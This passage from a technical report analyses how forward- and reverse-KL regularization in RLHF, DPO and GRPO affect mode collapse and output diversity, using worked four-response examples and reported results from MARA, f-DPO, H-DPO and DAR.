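$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}, \qquad \Lambda > \max_y r(y)$$

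where $\Lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It generally has to be found numerically. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses the same problem and splits the objective into a reward term and a term that imitates the reference policy's responses.

The table compares the two regularizers in the four-response example.

| D's reward | β | Regularizer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
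| 2 | 1 | reverse KL | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 1 | forward KL | 0.263 | 0.196 | 0.361 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.1 | reverse KL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.1 | forward KL | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.630 | 0.315 |
| 2.5 | 1 | reverse KL | 0.228 | 0.259 | 0.281 | 0.232 |
| 2.5 | 1 | forward KL | 0.230 | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.451 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | reverse KL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.987 |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | forward KL | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.940 |

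When C and D have equal rewards, C is still twice as likely as D under the forward regularizer. *SAGE* (2026) attributes the neglect of rare correct answers to reverse-KL regularization, but switching to forward KL wouldn't make them any more common relative to the other correct answers. With D's reward at 2.5 and $\beta$ at 1, the forward regularizer concentrates probability more than the reverse one, giving D 45% of the probability instead of 23%.

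The forward regularizer does produce more variety in the rows where $\beta$ is 0.1. When D's reward is 2, the forward regularizer's optimum has an entropy of 0.85 nats, compared with 0.64 for the reverse regularizer's. All of the extra variety comes from A and B, the two worse answers. A diversity score that ignores quality would be higher for the forward regularizer here, even though that regularizer does nothing to even out the probabilities of C and D. GX-Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by calling a distribution multimodal only if all the high-reward responses have high probability.

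They also prove that training with a forward-KL regularizer doesn't, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, because the target would have to change with the policy. This is another reason not to treat experiments with a forward-KL penalty as tests of a forward-KL fit. It also isn't always clear which penalty an algorithm uses. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Tang and Munos, note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

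*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of their paper, adds that the objective causes this collapse whichever algorithm optimizes it. DPO is derived from the same objective, so a DPO policy that reached the optimum would collapse in the same way.

### Rewarding rare good answers more

If the target is the problem, the remedy is to change it. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, it takes as its anchor, $z$, the good answer that is most likely under the reference policy. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

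$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second term is a bonus for rarity, just large enough to make the good answers equally likely under the target. In the four-response example, with a threshold of 2, C is the anchor and D's reward becomes 2.69 when $\beta$ is 1. C and D then each have a probability of 0.268. When $\beta$ is 0.1, each has a probability of almost exactly 0.5. The method would also make them equally likely if D's true reward were 2.5, so it removes any preference among answers above the threshold. It also can't reward an answer that the policy never samples.

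In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the correct format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, the model produced the two numbers about equally often in many runs and still learned the format.

The target can't fully explain those collapses. The two numbers have equal rewards, so the target keeps whatever ratio the base model had. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but some ended on 2, which is less likely under the target, so something about the training process must have contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

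The direction of the fit could matter here, because a reverse-KL update is weak for responses that the policy rarely produces. Suppose the four-response target puts all its probability on C and D, at 2 to 1, and training has left the policy with 99% on C and 1% on D. A gradient step on the forward KL would raise D's logit about eight times as much as the same step on the reverse KL. Both directions would eventually restore D, but a real run might end before that happens, or stop sampling D altogether.

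A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on user requests from WildChat with a learned reward model. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE. A different reward model scored answers to a separate set of prompts. The last column shows the estimated number of meaningfully different answers the model gave in ten attempts.

| Model | Held-out reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
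|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse-KL regularizer | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL regularizer | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO made wording more varied but meaning less varied, and barely changed the number of distinct answers. The forward-KL version of MARA scored higher than the reverse-KL version on all three diversity measures, but the standard errors (about 0.25 for distinct answers) are too large to conclude that the KL direction caused the difference.

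In drug design, an existing algorithm called REINVENT found more unique high-scoring molecules on average when MARA modified its rewards. On one task, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834. But the number of structurally distinct groups among those molecules fell from 67 to 59, so giving every good answer more weight didn't guarantee more structural variety.

### Experiments that reverse the regularizer

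Changing DPO's regularizer is easy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive f-DPO, which replaces the reverse-KL penalty with another divergence from the reference policy. For the forward KL, the implicit reward changes from $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = -\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

This expression comes from solving the forward-regularized optimum for the reward and dropping the constant $\Lambda$, which cancels when the loss compares two responses. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same. The derivation also covers the Jensen-Shannon divergence and others that lie between forward and reverse KL, but not total variation or chi-squared.

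Wang and colleagues expected the reverse-KL penalty to reduce diversity, and they report that developers can balance diversity against reward through their choice of divergence. The four-response table suggests why the two trade off. At a small $\beta$, the forward penalty leaves more probability on poor responses, which raises entropy and lowers average reward. This would occur even if DPO fitted each target perfectly, because changing the penalty changes the target.

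For GRPO-style training, two papers give different advice about the regularizer. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions of the KL to the reference policy on math problems with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for math, according to the paper. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend moving away from reverse KL, because models trained with verifiable rewards often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in many. The two findings are compatible if extra variety lowers accuracy on a single attempt but raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

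*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes GRPO's collapse to the reverse KL and instead uses an approximate forward KL over each group of sampled answers. But its explanation assumes the limit in which nothing rewards entropy, and it describes the target in that limit as a single highest-reward response. A forward-KL fit to that target would also produce a single response, so changing the direction would not add variety unless the target were also broader.

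### Changing entropy without changing direction

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, call DPO's divergence mode-seeking. They mean the regularizer, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, whereas Ji and colleagues mean the fit to the target policy, so both descriptions could be right even though they seem to contradict each other.

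Omura and colleagues also show that the reverse KL isn't always mode-seeking. When they fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians, minimizing the reverse KL sometimes produced a wide curve that covered both peaks and the valley between them. They attribute this to the entropy term in the reverse KL.

Their method, H-DPO, controls that entropy directly. It splits the reverse-KL penalty into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term and multiplies the entropy by $\alpha$:

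$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is proportional to $(\pi^*)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\pi^*$ is DPO's usual target. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 therefore sharpens the target, much as a lower sampling temperature would. In the four-response example, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 raises the ratio of C to D from 2 to about 2.4.

They trained models based on Mistral-7B with different values of $\alpha$ and measured the variety of responses at a sampling temperature of 1. Self-BLEU measures how much responses overlap, so lower values mean more variety. Distinct-2 measures the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

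| α | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.690 |
| 1.1 | 1.483 | 0.293 | 0.652 |
| 1.0 (DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
| 0.95 | 1.223 | 0.339 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 1.113 | 0.364 | 0.590 |
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.574 |

Every version trained on pairs in the same way and kept the trained policy as the first argument of the penalty, yet entropy varied by a factor of about 1.8. This is good evidence that the shape of the target controls diversity. A slightly sharper target also improved accuracy on some tasks. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 28.8% to 30.7%. The best gain on GSM8K, from 26.4% to 28.8%, was close to the variation between runs.

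### Penalties toward the previous policy

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a third KL, the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $\pi_t$ is the policy before the current update. This forward KL only limits the size of each update. It doesn't measure the distance to the target or the reference policy, so it doesn't make PPO mode-covering in Ji and colleagues' sense.

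He and colleagues' own variant, Dual-PPO, penalizes distance from both the initial policy, $\pi_0$, and the previous one:

$$\beta\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_t)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Both penalties are reverse KLs in this report's terms because the trained policy comes first, though the paper calls them forward KLs. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Dual-PPO beat the initial model in 88.4% of comparisons, or 90.4% with clipping, against 80.9% for PPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction, and win rates don't measure diversity.

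Their main method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), is more relevant, because it combines a forward-KL fit with samples from the latest policy. It fine-tunes on those samples with the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $A$ is the reward minus the average reward for the prompt. With $\alpha$ at 1, the target is the usual one, so this is essentially the missing experiment described earlier. He and colleagues report that DAR beat both online RLHF and online preference-optimization methods. A reverse-KL fit was therefore not necessary for good results.

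With $\alpha$ below 1, though, DAR's target moves at every iteration. If each update fitted its target exactly, the policy would converge to $\pi_0\exp(r/(\alpha\beta))$ after normalization, which is the usual target with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) In the four-response example, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 1, C's probability would end at 0.513 instead of 0.309. So a method that uses the forward KL at every step can end up with a more concentrated policy than one that uses the reverse KL.

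### Are DPO models more diverse?

GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. But comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning can't show that the KL direction is responsible. The same objective can increase or reduce diversity, depending on $\beta$. In the four-response example, the reference policy has an entropy of 1.03 nats, while the target has an entropy of 1.36 nats when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.64 nats when $\beta$ is 0.1.

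Testing the mode-covering view requires comparing DPO with PPO or GRPO, which the experiments above don't do. Omura and colleagues measured the diversity of DPO models without a PPO baseline, and GX-Chen and colleagues measured GRPO and RLOO without DPO. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ji and colleagues found that DPO gave too much probability to continuations that were rare under the reference policy, while Ren and Sutherland found that DPO made models much more confident in their top choice at each step. Neither result measures how many kinds of good answer survive.

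In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) trained PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same problem, a mixture of Gaussians with eight true modes. They used reference policies that covered either six modes or, after distillation into a smaller model, only three or four. The reward favored one mode, so the experiment tests whether a method can reach a rare mode, not whether it keeps several. The narrower reference policy consistently gave worse results, both in this experiment and with small SmolLM2 language models.

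Cha and Cho argue that DPO's gradient almost vanishes when the preferred response is very rare under the reference policy. This isn't true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls only as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. In a pair where C beat A, with $\beta$ at 1, the weight is still 0.14 when C is as likely as A. Their other explanation, that a policy seldom samples the responses its reference policy has lost, is more convincing for online methods. The same problem affects DPO if the preference pairs come from that reference policy.

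A fair comparison of DPO and PPO would have to give them the same target. Using the same $\beta$ isn't enough, because developers often rescale rewards for PPO, and multiplying a reward model's scores by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by ten. The comparison would also have to separate good answers from bad ones, since a DPO model could look more diverse only because it had stayed closer to the reference policy and still gave many of that policy's poor answers.
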